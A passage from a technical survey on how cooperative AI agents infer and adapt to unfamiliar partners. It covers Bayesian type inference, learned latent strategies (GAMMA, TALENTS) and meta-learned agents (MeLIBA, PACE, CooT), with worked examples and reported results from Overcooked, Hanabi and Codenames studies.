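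In the first experiment, each person played with five agents that did not adapt. Teams scored higher when the person's play resembled the policy listed in the table as the agent's best partner. The correlation was 0.83 for the 25 people who played shooter and 0.64 for the 29 who played bait. Scores between pairs of agents were therefore useful for predicting how well people and agents would do together.

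The second experiment had usable data from 71 people, who each played 15 games. Some played with the adaptive agent, some with an agent that kept one randomly chosen policy throughout, and some with an agent that picked a new policy at random for every game. When people played shooter, teams with the adaptive bait did 42.3% better than teams whose bait changed policy at random. Over the last ten games, the adaptive bait's lead over the fixed one was not statistically significant. It was clearly ahead in games 6 to 8, but then people with a fixed bait caught up as they got used to it.

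When people played bait, the adaptive agent did no better than the other agents. It matched most of these people to the same library policy and so responded in the same way 90% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that people may all play bait alike, and that the library may not represent how people play that role. A poor fit is plausible, since the policy that most people matched was the second worst of the bait policies whose scores they report.

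### When the partner is not on the list

Bayes' rule doesn't show when a type is missing, because the probabilities of the listed types always add up to 1. Suppose the partner makes soup 65% of the time, and the agent sees 65 soups and 35 salads in 100 episodes. The odds for type A over type B are then 4³⁰ to 1, so the agent is practically certain, wrongly, that its partner makes soup 80% of the time.

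This error is harmless in the ordinary recipe game, where soup is the right choice anyway. But if the agent could also bake bread, which goes with either dish and always scores 0.7, it would still choose soup, expecting 0.8 but getting 0.65.

Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts (2022), in *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*, used seven partner policies to measure how much an agent's Hanabi score drops when its partner's policy is missing from the list it chooses from. With one partner, the agent scored 22.96 out of 25 when the partner's policy was on the list and 10.44 when it was not. With another, the drop was only half a point, presumably because a similar policy remained on the list. After four games with the first partner, the agent's score had risen from 10.44 to 14.52. Even the best policy left on the list would have scored only 16.41 with that partner, so better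 inference could not have recovered the whole loss.

As a precaution, an agent can assume that every type sometimes acts out of character. Otherwise, if the partner takes an action that has zero probability under every listed type, the probability of every type drops to zero and the agent can learn nothing more. Bills, Blaylock and Archibald (2024) avoided this in *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy* by adding random noise to the types. They used the game Codenames, in which one player gives one-word clues to help a teammate pick out their team's words on a board. The types differed in their word embeddings, which are numerical representations of how words relate to each other.

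| Clue-giving agent | Games won with listed guessers | Games won with unlisted guessers |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent with a single embedding | 93% | 72% |
| Bayesian, assumes no noise | 96% | 76% |
| Bayesian, assumes noise | 86% | 87% |

Assuming noise made the agent give more cautious clues, so it lost some wins with the guessers it knew but gained more with those it didn't. The method worked less well for guessing. When Bayesian agents guessed for clue-givers not on their list, they won at most 53% of games, compared with 71% for the best agent with a single embedding. Bills and colleagues think this is because the guesser has to learn about both the board and the clue-giver from each clue, which leaves less evidence about either.

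### When the agent's own play distorts the evidence

A partner's behaviour also depends on what the agent does, and this seems to be why the agent that Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) built in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* failed. They generated three populations of about 310 rule-based Hanabi players and placed each player on a grid according to how often it gives a hint when it can and how much it knows about the cards it plays. For every occupied square, they worked out which policy scored best with the player there. Their "meta-agent" measures a new partner in the same way, finds the nearest square and uses the policy for that square.

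With partners from the population used to build it, the meta-agent averaged 10.37 points. A single policy chosen to do well with the whole population averaged 12.25, so trying to adapt lowered the score. When Canaan and colleagues told the meta-agent the correct square, it averaged 12.99, so its responses were good and the problem was in identifying the partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, its estimate of how much its partner knew about cards when playing them was off by 0.27 on average, although each square was only 0.05 wide.

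The original measurements came from players paired with their own copies. If a player plays any card that seems safe enough, how much it knows about that card depends on the hints it has received. The meta-agent gives different hints from the player's own copy, so the same player falls in a different square when paired with the meta-agent.

Bayes' rule can avoid this mistake because μ_z(b | s) is the probability that the partner takes action b in the situation s it faces, including the hints the agent has given. A later version of the work, *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad Hoc Partners in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2023), switches to this approach. The new meta-agent keeps a belief over whole partner policies. In runs of ten games with the same partner, it did better than a version that never updated its belief, provided the partners came from the population used to build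 it.

The types must still respond to the same things the partner does. Suppose the partner copies the agent's last recipe, but the list contains only types A and B. If the agent always makes soup, the partner will too. After five episodes, the agent will give odds of 1,024 to 1 that its partner prefers soup, although the partner has no preference.

### The likeliest type or the whole belief

Once an agent has a belief, it can act as though the most likely type were certain, or it can weigh every type by its probability. If the only dishes are soup and salad and the only types are A and B, both methods always pick the same dish. They can differ when there is a safe option. Suppose again that bread always scores 0.7, and that type A has a probability of 0.6. An agent that treats type A as certain expects 0.8 from soup, so it makes soup. An agent that weighs both types expects 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4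 × 0.2 = 0.56 from soup, so it bakes bread. For this second agent, soup is the better choice only when type A's probability is above 5/6.

Bills and colleagues' clue-giver weighs every type in this way, which may be why it could beat every agent with a single embedding. *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements* (2026) provides evidence from a related problem, in which agents search for objects in a simulated household. All the agents completed every task, but those that planned with a full set of probabilities took 95 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those that committed to one guess about each object's location. The agents were uncertain about objects, so the size of the gain may not carry over to partners.

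Acting on the most likely type takes much less computation, because the agent plans for one type of partner instead of many. It also suits Bayesian Delegation, whose cooks coordinate easily once they settle on the same allocation of tasks.

### When a test is worth its cost

In the recipe game, the agent sees the partner's dish whatever it makes, so it can learn about types A and B without giving up points. Sometimes the agent has to do something unusual to learn more. Suppose both players have made soup so far, and the partner is equally likely to be someone who always makes soup or someone who copies the agent's last recipe. Making salad once would show which type the partner is. In the ordinary recipe game, this test would lose points without improving the agent's later choices, because soup is a best choice with either partner.

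Now let a shared salad score 2 points and a shared soup 1, with N episodes left. If the agent keeps making soup, it scores N. If it makes salad twice, it scores 0 the first time, because either partner still makes soup. The second time it scores 1 on average, because half of the possible partners have followed it. From then on it knows which partner it has and averages 1.5 per episode: 2 with the copier and 1 with the soup cook. Its total is

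0 + 1 + 1.5 × (N − 2),

which is greater than N if more than four episodes are left. With ten left, testing earns 13 points on average instead of 10. A test pays only if its result could change what the agent does, and if enough episodes remain for the gain to cover the cost.

The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes methods that include this "value of information" when they compare actions. A full calculation has to follow every way the belief might change, so a simpler method by Chalkiadakis and Boutilier considers only the next change and treats the belief as constant after that. The survey also warns against testing by acting at random, because this ignores how the test may affect the partner. With the grim-trigger partner described earlier, for example, one mismatch would lose the agent a point in every later episode.

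Seeking information for its own sake has a similar weakness. The probing rule in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) chooses the actions expected to change the agent's belief the most. In the ordinary recipe game, an agent following such a rule would make the salad that gives it no useful information.

In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that tries to learn a person's goal while still making progress on the task. The robot takes turns with a person who has one of 30 meals in mind and sticks to it. It looks for "critical decision points", situations in which different meals call for different next actions. If the ingredients on the table could become a salad or a stew, the robot fetches the remaining ingredients that both meals need, which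 helps whichever meal the person is making. The person then has to reveal the goal by putting the kale in the bowl or in the pan. The robot inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods it was compared with, including Bayesian Delegation, which Ghose and colleagues say has trouble telling goals apart when recipes share many steps.

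## Learning playing styles from recorded games

Designers can't write down every way a person might play a game like Overcooked, but they can collect recordings of many games and train a neural network to find how the players differ. The network summarises each player's style as a short list of numbers called a latent strategy. The agent can then train with simulated partners that play in these styles, and some agents also work out which style their current partner is using.

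### Simulated players, people or both

Recordings of simulated players are cheap. Designers train a population of agents and have them play one another, and they use several methods to make the population varied:

- Fictitious co-play runs self-play from several random starts and also keeps earlier, less skilled versions of each agent.
- Maximum entropy population training adds a reward for variety across the population.
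- CoMeDi favours agents that score badly with one another, so that they settle on different conventions, and includes a safeguard against sabotage.
- Behaviour preferences give each agent a bonus or a penalty for particular jobs, such as washing plates.

Recorded human games show how people really play, but they are scarce. Carroll and colleagues' public dataset has only 12 to 17 games for each of the five original kitchens. By contrast, Liang and colleagues generated 100,000 simulated games for each of their datasets. Their method, GAMMA, can learn from simulated players, people or both.

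### How a variational autoencoder works

GAMMA learns styles with a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. Training repeats four steps:

1. The encoder reads a stretch of one player's game, τ. It outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the latent strategy z, because a short recording leaves the style uncertain.
2. The training program draws one z at random from that range.
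3. The decoder receives z and the current situation o, and predicts the player's next actions a.
4. The program adjusts both networks to increase the objective below.

The decoder can already see the kitchen, so z helps only with what the kitchen leaves open, such as which of two useful jobs this player prefers. The objective is

L = E_{z ∼ q(z | τ)}[log p(a | z, o)] − β · KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I)).

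Here q(z | τ) is the encoder's distribution over z, and p(a | z, o) is the probability the decoder gave to the actions the player took. The first term rises as the predictions improve. The second is a penalty weighted by β. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from N(0, I), a standard bell curve centred on zero.

The penalty pulls the codes together, so nearby codes tend to produce similar play. A designer can then create a new player by drawing z from the bell curve. Without the penalty, the encoder could give every recording its own isolated code, and a z chosen from the gaps between codes might produce senseless play.

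The recipe game shows how the two terms compete. Suppose the recordings come equally from types A and B, the two cooks from earlier who make soup 80% and 20% of the time. Without z, the decoder can only give each dish a probability of 0.5, for an average log probability of −0.693. If z reveals the type, the average rises to −0.500, a gain of 0.193 per dish. Now let the encoder use a single number, with mean 2 for type A, mean −2 for type B and a standard deviation of 0.5. The divergence is

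½ (2² + 0.5² − 1 − ln 0.5²) ≈ 2.3.

With β = 1, this code improves the training objective only if the decoder uses it to predict more than 12 dishes, while with β = 0.05 one dish is enough. If β is too high, the encoder scores better on the objective by ignoring real differences between players.

### What GAMMA found

Once trained, the decoder can simulate any number of partners. Before each practice episode, GAMMA draws a z, and the decoder plays the whole episode in that style. The agent trains with reinforcement learning and never receives z.

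Liang and colleagues first trained the autoencoder on simulated games and then adjusted it with human ones. They also averaged the codes of the human recordings and drew practice partners from a bell curve around that average. This makes the practice partners more like the average person, but it can't represent separate groups of people. If half the people had a code of 2 and half had −2, the average would be 0 and the practice partners would be the same as before.

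Eighty people played one-minute games with the resulting agents in two kitchens. In Counter Circuit, the cooks can pass items across a central counter or carry them around it. Multi-strategy Counter adds tomatoes, and a wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. In the table, "direct" means the agent practised with either the simulated population itself or a model that imitates the human recordings. "Generated" means the agent practised with partners from the autoencoder.

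| Source of recordings | Counter Circuit: direct / generated | Multi-strategy Counter: direct / generated |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26 / 58 | 34 / 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 / 72 | 27 / 35 |
| Maximum entropy | 76 / 81 | 64 / 88 |
| People | 54 / 60 | 85 / 78 |
| Maximum entropy and people | – / 91 | – / 93 |

Generated partners raised the average score with every simulated population, although one of the increases, from 76 to 81, was not statistically significant. They were less reliable with human recordings alone. The mixture had the highest average in both kitchens, but its lead over imitating people in Multi-strategy Counter (93 to 85) was not significant. Only 38 short human recordings came from that kitchen, yet imitating them still worked better than practising directly with any of the simulated populations.

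The CoMeDi scores in Multi-strategy Counter were low because the recordings left out a playing style. An onion cook and a tomato cook can ruin each other's soup beyond repair, so the safeguard against sabotage kept such pairs out of the population. No CoMeDi agent used tomatoes, and the autoencoder therefore never learned to generate a partner that did.

Training on a small set of human recordings can also make an agent play worse. In an early experiment, Liang and colleagues adjusted both the encoder and the decoder to the human games, and the agent scored 34 with people in Multi-strategy Counter. When they adjusted only the decoder, the agent scored 104. They attribute the lower score to overfitting, meaning the networks learned the details of a few games instead of general habits. A larger β mostly solved the problem in later simulations.

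### TALENTS: from a style to a response

In GAMMA, the agent has to work out for itself how to respond to each partner. Liang and colleagues also tried giving the agent z directly. It learned faster, but its score fell as training continued, which they again attribute to overfitting.

TALENTS, the agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, replaces the continuous z with a small number of groups. It plays a version of Overcooked with two recipes, three cooking stations and orders that expire. The method has four stages.

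Each dataset contains 500 to 700 recorded games between simulated players, with 2,400 timesteps per game. The encoder reads 50 timesteps and summarises them in eight numbers. The decoder uses these numbers to predict the next 50 actions.

The designers grouped the codes with an algorithm called k-means, which places k centres among the codes, assigns each code to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its codes, and repeats the last two steps. To choose k, they used silhouette analysis, which checks whether codes lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. This gave 11 groups in the open kitchen. When the designers trained agents with other numbers of groups, 11 also gave the highest score, 866, compared with 651 for a single group. The score did not rise steadily with the number of groups, as four groups scored lower than one.

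**The agent learns a response to each group.** Before each practice episode, the program picks a group and tells the agent which one it is. The decoder then plays a partner from that group. The agent's network scores every possible action, and the group adds a learned bonus or penalty to each score. In the recipe game, if soup and salad had equal scores, a bonus of 2 for soup would raise its probability from 50% to 88%. When the designers instead supplied the group as an ordinary input, the agent's behavior differed less between partners. Because the bonuses are the same in every situation, a group can make the agent more likely to wash plates in general, but not only when the sink is full.

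At every timestep during play, the agent updates its belief about which group the partner belongs to, using the decoder's predictions for each group and the fixed-share algorithm. It then responds as if the partner certainly belonged to the most likely group. It does not run the partner's moves through the encoder, because people's moves may differ too much from the recordings for the encoder to summarise them well.

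At every timestep, the agent spreads 40% of its belief equally across the groups, so the belief depends mostly on the partner's last few actions. This suits a partner who changes jobs mid-game, but is less suited to learning what one person tends to do over a series of games. The agent also starts every episode with equal belief in all groups.

### Scores with simulated partners

The designers tested TALENTS with 12 behaviour-preference partners that it had not met in training. They compared it with GAMMA and with a plain best-response agent, which practised directly with the population and had no separate method for identifying partners. These are the average scores when all three learned from a behaviour-preference population:

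| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Plain best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

The designers repeated the comparison with two other training populations. TALENTS beat GAMMA in 11 of the 12 combinations of kitchen and population, and it beat the plain agent in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. A further test included E3T, an agent that predicts its teammate's actions and trains by self-play with a partner that sometimes acts at random. E3T averaged 549, compared with 606 for TALENTS and 374 for GAMMA.

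TALENTS had a less consistent advantage over GAMMA when Goel and colleagues tested both agents for their own study. It scored higher in six of nine combinations of kitchen and partner group, but two of those six leads were tiny compared with the variation between games. Its largest lead, 1,101 to 692, was in the open kitchen with partners who preferred fetching ingredients.

To test tracking, a TALENTS experiment replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had different preferences. A version of TALENTS that updated its belief without fixed share kept placing the new partner in the first partner's group, much like the plain Bayesian agent that needs 21 salads to overturn 20 soups. This version earned less than TALENTS in the second half.

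### The study with 119 people

The designers recruited 119 people online and assigned each to the open, hallway or Forced Coordination kitchen. Everyone played one four-minute game with each of the three agents, in random order. People take only three or four actions in the time an agent can take ten, so the designers slowed the agents.

Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either other agent, although TALENTS had never trained on human games. People also rated it higher than the plain agent for trust and for how smoothly the team worked, but the study found no such difference between TALENTS and GAMMA. The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. Judging from the reported statistics, about 86 people remained for the score analysis and 64 for the ratings analysis.

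The main result combines the three kitchens, so it does not show whether people in Forced Coordination did better with TALENTS or with the plain agent. Each person also played with each agent only once, so the study supports adapting within a game but does not show whether TALENTS would keep its lead over a series of games, as people get used to the other agents.

### Why the plain agent won in Forced Coordination

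In Forced Coordination, neither cook can finish a dish alone, so an agent whose partner does nothing useful earns no reward, whatever it tries. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* suggests that this is why TALENTS and GAMMA did worse there. Both train with a wide range of generated partners, many of them ineffective, so they get less feedback on how to do the basic job well.

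TALENTS probably makes this worse by practising more often with groups of partners that produce low scores. This usually focuses training where the agent can improve, but in Forced Coordination it focuses training on partners with whom the agent can hardly score at all. The designers did not test this explanation by retraining without the preference for low-scoring groups. If they are right, a wider variety of styles helps only while most of the generated partners can still do their share of the work.

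### Grouping partners by the response they need

The autoencoder groups players by how they act, but an agent has to choose the response that suits them. Two players who take different routes to the soup pot may be put in different groups even though the same policy is best with both.

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, group simulated partners by score instead. Each member of their population is a pair of players, such as A₁ and A₂, who trained together. The similarity of pairs A and B is

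s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)],

which compares their scores after swapping partners with their original scores. Two pairs of soup cooks have a similarity of 1, whatever routes they take. A soup pair and a salad pair have a similarity of 0. The method then trains a separate policy for each group. It needs players that can be run in new pairings, so it can't be applied directly to recordings of people, who aren't available to play with everyone else in the dataset.

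### When the agent cannot see its partner

TALENTS requires access to every action its partner takes. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) introduced LIAM, which can work without that access once trained. Its encoder summarizes only the agent's own observations and actions, and during training a decoder learns to reconstruct from that summary what the partner saw and did. After training, the agent no longer uses the decoder and chooses its actions using its current observation and the encoder's summary.

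In one test game, two players must each walk to the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour, so they send each other messages. In one episode, a red agent first misidentified itself as blue and headed for the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages, and the partner's reactions led it to correct the mistake. Within ten timesteps, the summary usually held enough information to identify the agent's colour and predict the partner's action, both with over 90% accuracy. Scores dropped when the encoder's input left out the agent's own actions, since the partner's reactions are hard to interpret without the messages that caused them.

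In all three games, LIAM scored closer to a version that could see everything its partner saw and did than to one with no partner model. A variational version did worse than the ordinary one, which Papoudakis and colleagues attribute to an overly restrictive penalty term. In each game, LIAM trained with ten fixed partner policies and was scored with the same ten, so the scores do not measure how well it would play with a new partner. The method fails if the partner's actions have no effect on what the agent observes.

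### Learning distinct responses

Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, skip identifying the partner's style. Their agent, PASD, learns five or six skills of its own, which are short patterns of behaviour. A high-level policy picks a skill, and a low-level policy carries it out until the agent switches.

Agents of this kind often learn skills that are all alike. PASD therefore earns an extra reward when the situations that arise under one skill resemble one another, even with different partners, and differ from those that arise under other skills. This reward has more influence than the game score early in training, and less later. It doesn't use the partner's identity, so the agent must still learn from the score which skill suits which partner. In demonstration games in Coordination Ring, the agent used different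 skills depending on whether a person moved clockwise or anticlockwise.

Nineteen people completed games with PASD and with HiPT, an earlier agent that also learns skills. Average scores were 30% to 75% higher with PASD, depending on the kitchen. That is promising for a design without an explicit partner model, but the study was small and did not compare PASD with GAMMA or TALENTS.

### People unlike the recordings

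An agent that relies on recorded styles treats an unfamiliar person as an example of the most similar style it knows. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, an earlier paper on TALENTS, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that this lowers performance only to a limited extent, because the agent will still do as well as the best response to the closest style from training. But the fixed-share guarantee covers only the quality of the agent's predictions, which does not ensure a good score.

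Suppose the recordings contain only types A and B, and the agent meets someone who alternates between soup and salad. With fixed share at α = 0.1, the agent predicts this person about as well as either type alone would. But type A has the most weight after each soup and type B after each salad, so the agent repeats the person's last dish, which is wrong in every episode after the first. An agent that ignored the partner and always made soup would score in half the episodes.

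Like Bayes' rule with a missing type, TALENTS gives no warning here, because it compares the groups only with one another.

A wider range of recordings reduces the risk. *PopGen* (2026) uses a language model to describe varied ways of playing and turns the descriptions into simulated partners. Practising with them improved an agent's results with its worst partners, but nobody has yet tested the agent with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) gives simulated partners human-like limits on perception and movement. These partners behave like real players overall but differ less from one another.

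An agent that learns from recordings of a single kitchen is also unprepared for a different one. Zhang and colleagues tested agents in 100 new kitchens, and those trained in only one kitchen failed, even if they had practised with a varied population of partners. Their own agent trained with many partners in many kitchens while learning to predict the next state of the game, and its internal summary came to reflect its partner's skill.

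## Training an agent that adapts without being told how

TALENTS identifies a partner's style in one step and picks a response in another, because its designers built it that way. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, leaves the whole procedure to training. The designer supplies a large collection of partners and gives the agent a memory. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a partner at random from the collection.
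2. The agent plays a whole series with that partner, keeping its memory from one episode to the next.
3. The program adds up everything the agent scored, including in the early episodes when it knew nothing about the partner.
4. The program adjusts the agent's network to raise this total, clears the memory and draws another partner.

After training, the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, and only the memory changes during play. In a recurrent network, the memory is a list of numbers that the network recalculates at every timestep from the previous list and the latest observation.

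In the recipe game, suppose half the partners in the collection always make soup, the other half always make salad, and a series lasts five episodes. A policy that ignores the partner averages 2.5 points, and one that copies the partner's last dish averages 4.5. Training therefore favours copying, although nobody told the agent that partners have types. If the program cleared the memory after every episode, the agent could never average more than 2.5. If the collection held only soup cooks, "always soup" would earn all 5 points and the agent would have no reason to watch its partner.

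### Paying to find out

The best policy that this training could find is called Bayes-optimal. Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, define it as the policy with the highest expected score over a fixed period, averaged over the partners the agent might meet:

max over π of E_{z ∼ P}[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K].

Here P is the prior over partner types z, and K is the number of timesteps in the period, which can cover a whole series. The agent has to earn this total without knowing z, so it chooses actions from the state s and its belief b. If V_k(s, b) is the most it can expect from the last k timesteps, then

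V_k(s, b) = max over a of E[r + V_{k−1}(s′, b′)],

where s′ is the next state and b′ is the belief after the agent has seen what happened. An action can be worth taking for its immediate reward r or for the better-informed belief b′. A Bayes-optimal agent pays to find something out only if it expects to earn back the cost before time runs out. In the earlier game where a shared salad scored more than a shared soup, for example, it would test the partner with ten episodes left but not with three.

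*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) compares ways of exploring in a small problem without a partner. An agent has six episodes of 15 steps each to find and revisit a goal hidden on a grid. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible squares in a sensible order, and from the second episode it does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. Posterior sampling, which needs less computation, picks one possible goal at random from its belief about where the goal is, walks straight to it, then picks another. It keeps revisiting squares it has already searched and takes six episodes to reach the same level. VariBAD, which learned to explore by meta-learning, takes three episodes to reach it.

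Calculating the Bayes-optimal policy exactly is impractical in all but the smallest games, so meta-learning only approximates it. Even a perfect approximation would be optimal only for the prior P, which in practice is the designer's collection of partners.

### MeLIBA: character and mental state

MeLIBA, an agent built by Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, learns a belief about its partner alongside its policy. It describes the partner with two latent variables: a "character", m, which is fixed for a given partner, and a "mental state", m_t, which can change at every timestep. Suppose a partner makes soup until the agent has made salad three times in a row, and then switches to salad. The partner's character would include the number three, and its mental state would be the count so far.

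MeLIBA uses a variational autoencoder, as GAMMA does. At each timestep t, a recurrent encoder reads the game so far and outputs a mean and a spread for both variables. Together these make up the belief q_t. A decoder then predicts everything the partner will do until the end of the game. Training raises

L_t = E_{q_t}[log p(partner's future actions | m, m_t)] − KL(q_t ‖ q_{t−1}).

The penalty compares the agent's current belief with its belief one timestep earlier, whereas GAMMA's penalty uses a fixed bell curve for the comparison. The belief therefore moves only as far as better predictions justify. This imitates Bayes' rule, in which the old belief serves as the prior for the next update. The full objective is J + λ Σ_t L_t, where J is the agent's expected total score and λ sets how much the predictions count. In the experiments, the score trained only the policy, and the encoder learned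 only from the predictions.

The policy receives the state together with the mean and spread of the belief. An earlier agent, LIOM, gave its policy a single value drawn at random from the belief, which hides how sure the agent is. Suppose the learned code is 2 for type A, who usually makes soup, and −2 for type B, who usually makes salad. A draw of 1.5 could come from an agent that is nearly certain of type A or from one that is completely unsure. A policy that receives only 1.5 must treat both cases alike, even though the first agent should make soup and the second should bake bread if that safe option exists.

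### What MeLIBA's experiments support

Zintgraf and colleagues first used Chicken, a competitive game in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 8 points. If both swerve they get 1 each, and if both go straight they lose 1 each. The other driver followed one of three hand-written policies, swerving after the agent had swerved once, twice or three times in a row. The agent played 13 rounds with the same driver. Its best plan was to swerve until the other driver did, which revealed that driver's policy, and then to go straight whenever the other driver was about to swerve.

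MeLIBA learned this plan. Its character variable separated the three drivers within one or two rounds, and its mental-state variable counted swerves. A version without the mental state scored lower, and LIOM did much worse, but these results aren't clean evidence for the argument about uncertainty. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that random draws from such a small code made LIOM's training unstable, and LIOM's decoder also can't represent a partner who reacts to past moves. RL², a plain recurrent network with no partner model, also learned the game quickly.

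The second game, Treasure Hunt, is cooperative. Two players collect coloured coins on a grid and carry them to the bank of the same colour. Some partners collect only one colour and others alternate, so the agent does best by working out which colour to leave to its partner. MeLIBA, the version without a mental state and LIOM all scored about 10. RL² scored 7.7, and a policy trained to do well on average, without adapting, scored 1.3. Predicting the partner's actions clearly helped, but giving the policy the whole belief made no difference. The whole belief probably matters most in games that offer a safe option or a way to test the partner by sacrificing some reward, and Treasure Hunt has neither.

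In both games, the partner starts each new game with no memory of earlier ones. MeLIBA can therefore learn about a partner who reacts during a game, but not about one who changes between games. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest adding a third variable to represent how the partner learns, but leave this to future work.

### PACE: a reward for identifying the partner

Meta-learning can fail if the agent has to complete several steps before adapting earns any reward. It must go and look at the partner, recognise what it sees and then respond correctly. Early in training it can't do the last two, so looking only wastes time and the agent soon stops looking.

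Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a kitchen game with this problem in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*. A counter separates the agent, who prepares dishes on the left, from a partner who delivers them on the right. A wall also divides the kitchen into an upper and a lower room, and players see only the room they are in. Each partner has a favourite among nine recipes and handles only its ingredients and dishes. To identify the partner's favourite, the agent may have to walk into the lower room, which earns no reward in itself. A series lasts five episodes of a few dozen timesteps each.

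Their agent, PACE, trains with 18 partners and has an extra network that guesses which of them it is playing with. The reward at each timestep is

r = r_task + c · h(ψ | C),

where C is the agent's record of the series so far and h(ψ | C) is the probability that the extra network gives to the true partner, ψ. With 18 equally likely partners, h starts at about 0.06 and approaches 1 as the record becomes more revealing. The agent collects this bonus at every timestep, so it gains more by identifying the partner early. The weight c starts at 0.2. At that level, a fully identified partner is worth 10 points over 50 timesteps, as much as delivering a finished dish.

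Ma and colleagues steadily lower c, the weight on the bonus, to zero during training, so only the task reward counts by the end. The bonus also can't be used with a new partner, because the program wouldn't have the right answer.

The table gives success rates with nine simulated partners that were not in the training collection.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PACE | 55.3% |
| PACE without the bonus | 17.3% |
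| PACE without the bonus or the guessing network | 14.3% |
| Best of five other agents | 11.1% |

The agent that scored 11.1% was a plain recurrent network that kept its memory across all five episodes, so memory alone was not enough in this kitchen. PACE visited the lower room about once per series, while the version without the bonus learned never to go there.

PACE still depends heavily on the variety of its training partners. When Ma and colleagues kept 18 training partners but reduced the number of favourite recipes among them, success fell to 48.6% with six recipes, 39.2% with four and 19.3% with two. The agent seems to learn a response to each preference it has met, more than a general method for discovering preferences. It also suits partners who behave consistently, because its encoder averages over everything in the series and so loses the order of events. To handle sudden changes,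 Ma and colleagues added a hand-written rule that clears the memory when results drop. When the partner changed halfway through ten episodes, PACE succeeded 43.5% of the time.

They also tested how the length of the training series affects exploration, using a three-card version of poker. Players see the opponent's card only if neither of them folds, so learning how an opponent bets can mean losing chips. An agent trained on series of 20 hands won the most over the first 20, at 0.029 chips per hand. Over 150 hands it averaged 0.046, compared with 0.053 for an agent trained on series of that length. Bayes-optimal agents for the two lengths should differ in the same way. A designer therefore needs some idea, before training an agent, of how long people will play with it.

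In a small study, ten people played 54 series in the divided kitchen. Teams succeeded 50.4% of the time with PACE and 7.4% with an agent that remembered past episodes but had no bonus for exploring.

### CooT: imitating players who already know the partner

The agent in *CooT*, also called CooT, learns by imitation instead of from its own score. It is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which can look back over a long sequence and give weight to the relevant parts. Its designers took 36 simulated partners with different hidden preferences, trained a best response to each, and recorded the pairs playing. A training example combines five recorded episodes C with one partner, a separately chosen situation s, and the action â that the partner's best response takes in that situation. Training lowers

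−log p(â | s, C),

which means raising the probability that CooT gives to the expert's action. During play, CooT starts with an empty record, adds each episode as it ends and keeps the latest five. In a test in Coordination Ring, keeping seven lowered the score from 41 to 36, perhaps because the oldest episodes no longer showed how the pair was playing.

The designers tested CooT for 50 episodes with each of 10 or 15 unfamiliar simulated partners. The table compares it with three other agents. HSP trained by reinforcement learning with a population of partners that preferred particular behaviours, and "imitation" learned to copy the same best responses as CooT but had no memory.

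| Kitchen | CooT | HSP | Imitation | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 38 | 41 | 26 | 34 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 46 | 29 | 9 | 4 |
| Counter Circuit | 28 | 21 | 11 | 2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 129 | 134 | 109 | 124 |
| Bothway Coordination | 102 | 55 | 99 | 15 |

Adaptation explains little of CooT's large lead over HSP in Bothway Coordination, since imitation without memory did almost as well. The best evidence for adaptation comes from the ring with several recipes, where memory raised the score from 9 to 46. Averaged over all the kitchens, CooT improved for about 15 episodes and then levelled off. Its record holds only five episodes, so the later gains presumably came from replacing worse episodes with better ones.

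PACE did badly in these tests. CooT's designers argue that PACE matches each new partner to one from training, which fails when the partner behaves in a new way. These kitchens also have no hidden rooms, so a bonus for going to look helps less.

Thirty-six people then played Coordination Ring with CooT and three other agents, for eight rounds in a row with each. The average score was 63.5 with CooT and 53.0 with the next best agent, though the margins of error overlap (±9.5 and ±5.1). Half of the participants chose CooT as their favourite, but its adaptivity rating of 3.1 was only slightly above the runner-up's 2.9. The average scores cover all eight rounds, so they don't separate the agent's learning from the person's.

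CooT's training doesn't teach it to give up reward for information, because each expert it imitates was trained for one particular partner and had nothing to find out. In the bread example, soup is the best response to one type of cook and salad to the other, so no expert ever bakes bread. An agent that copies these experts won't bake it either, even in the first episode, when it has no information about its partner and bread would be the best choice.

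### Do partner models arise without being built in?

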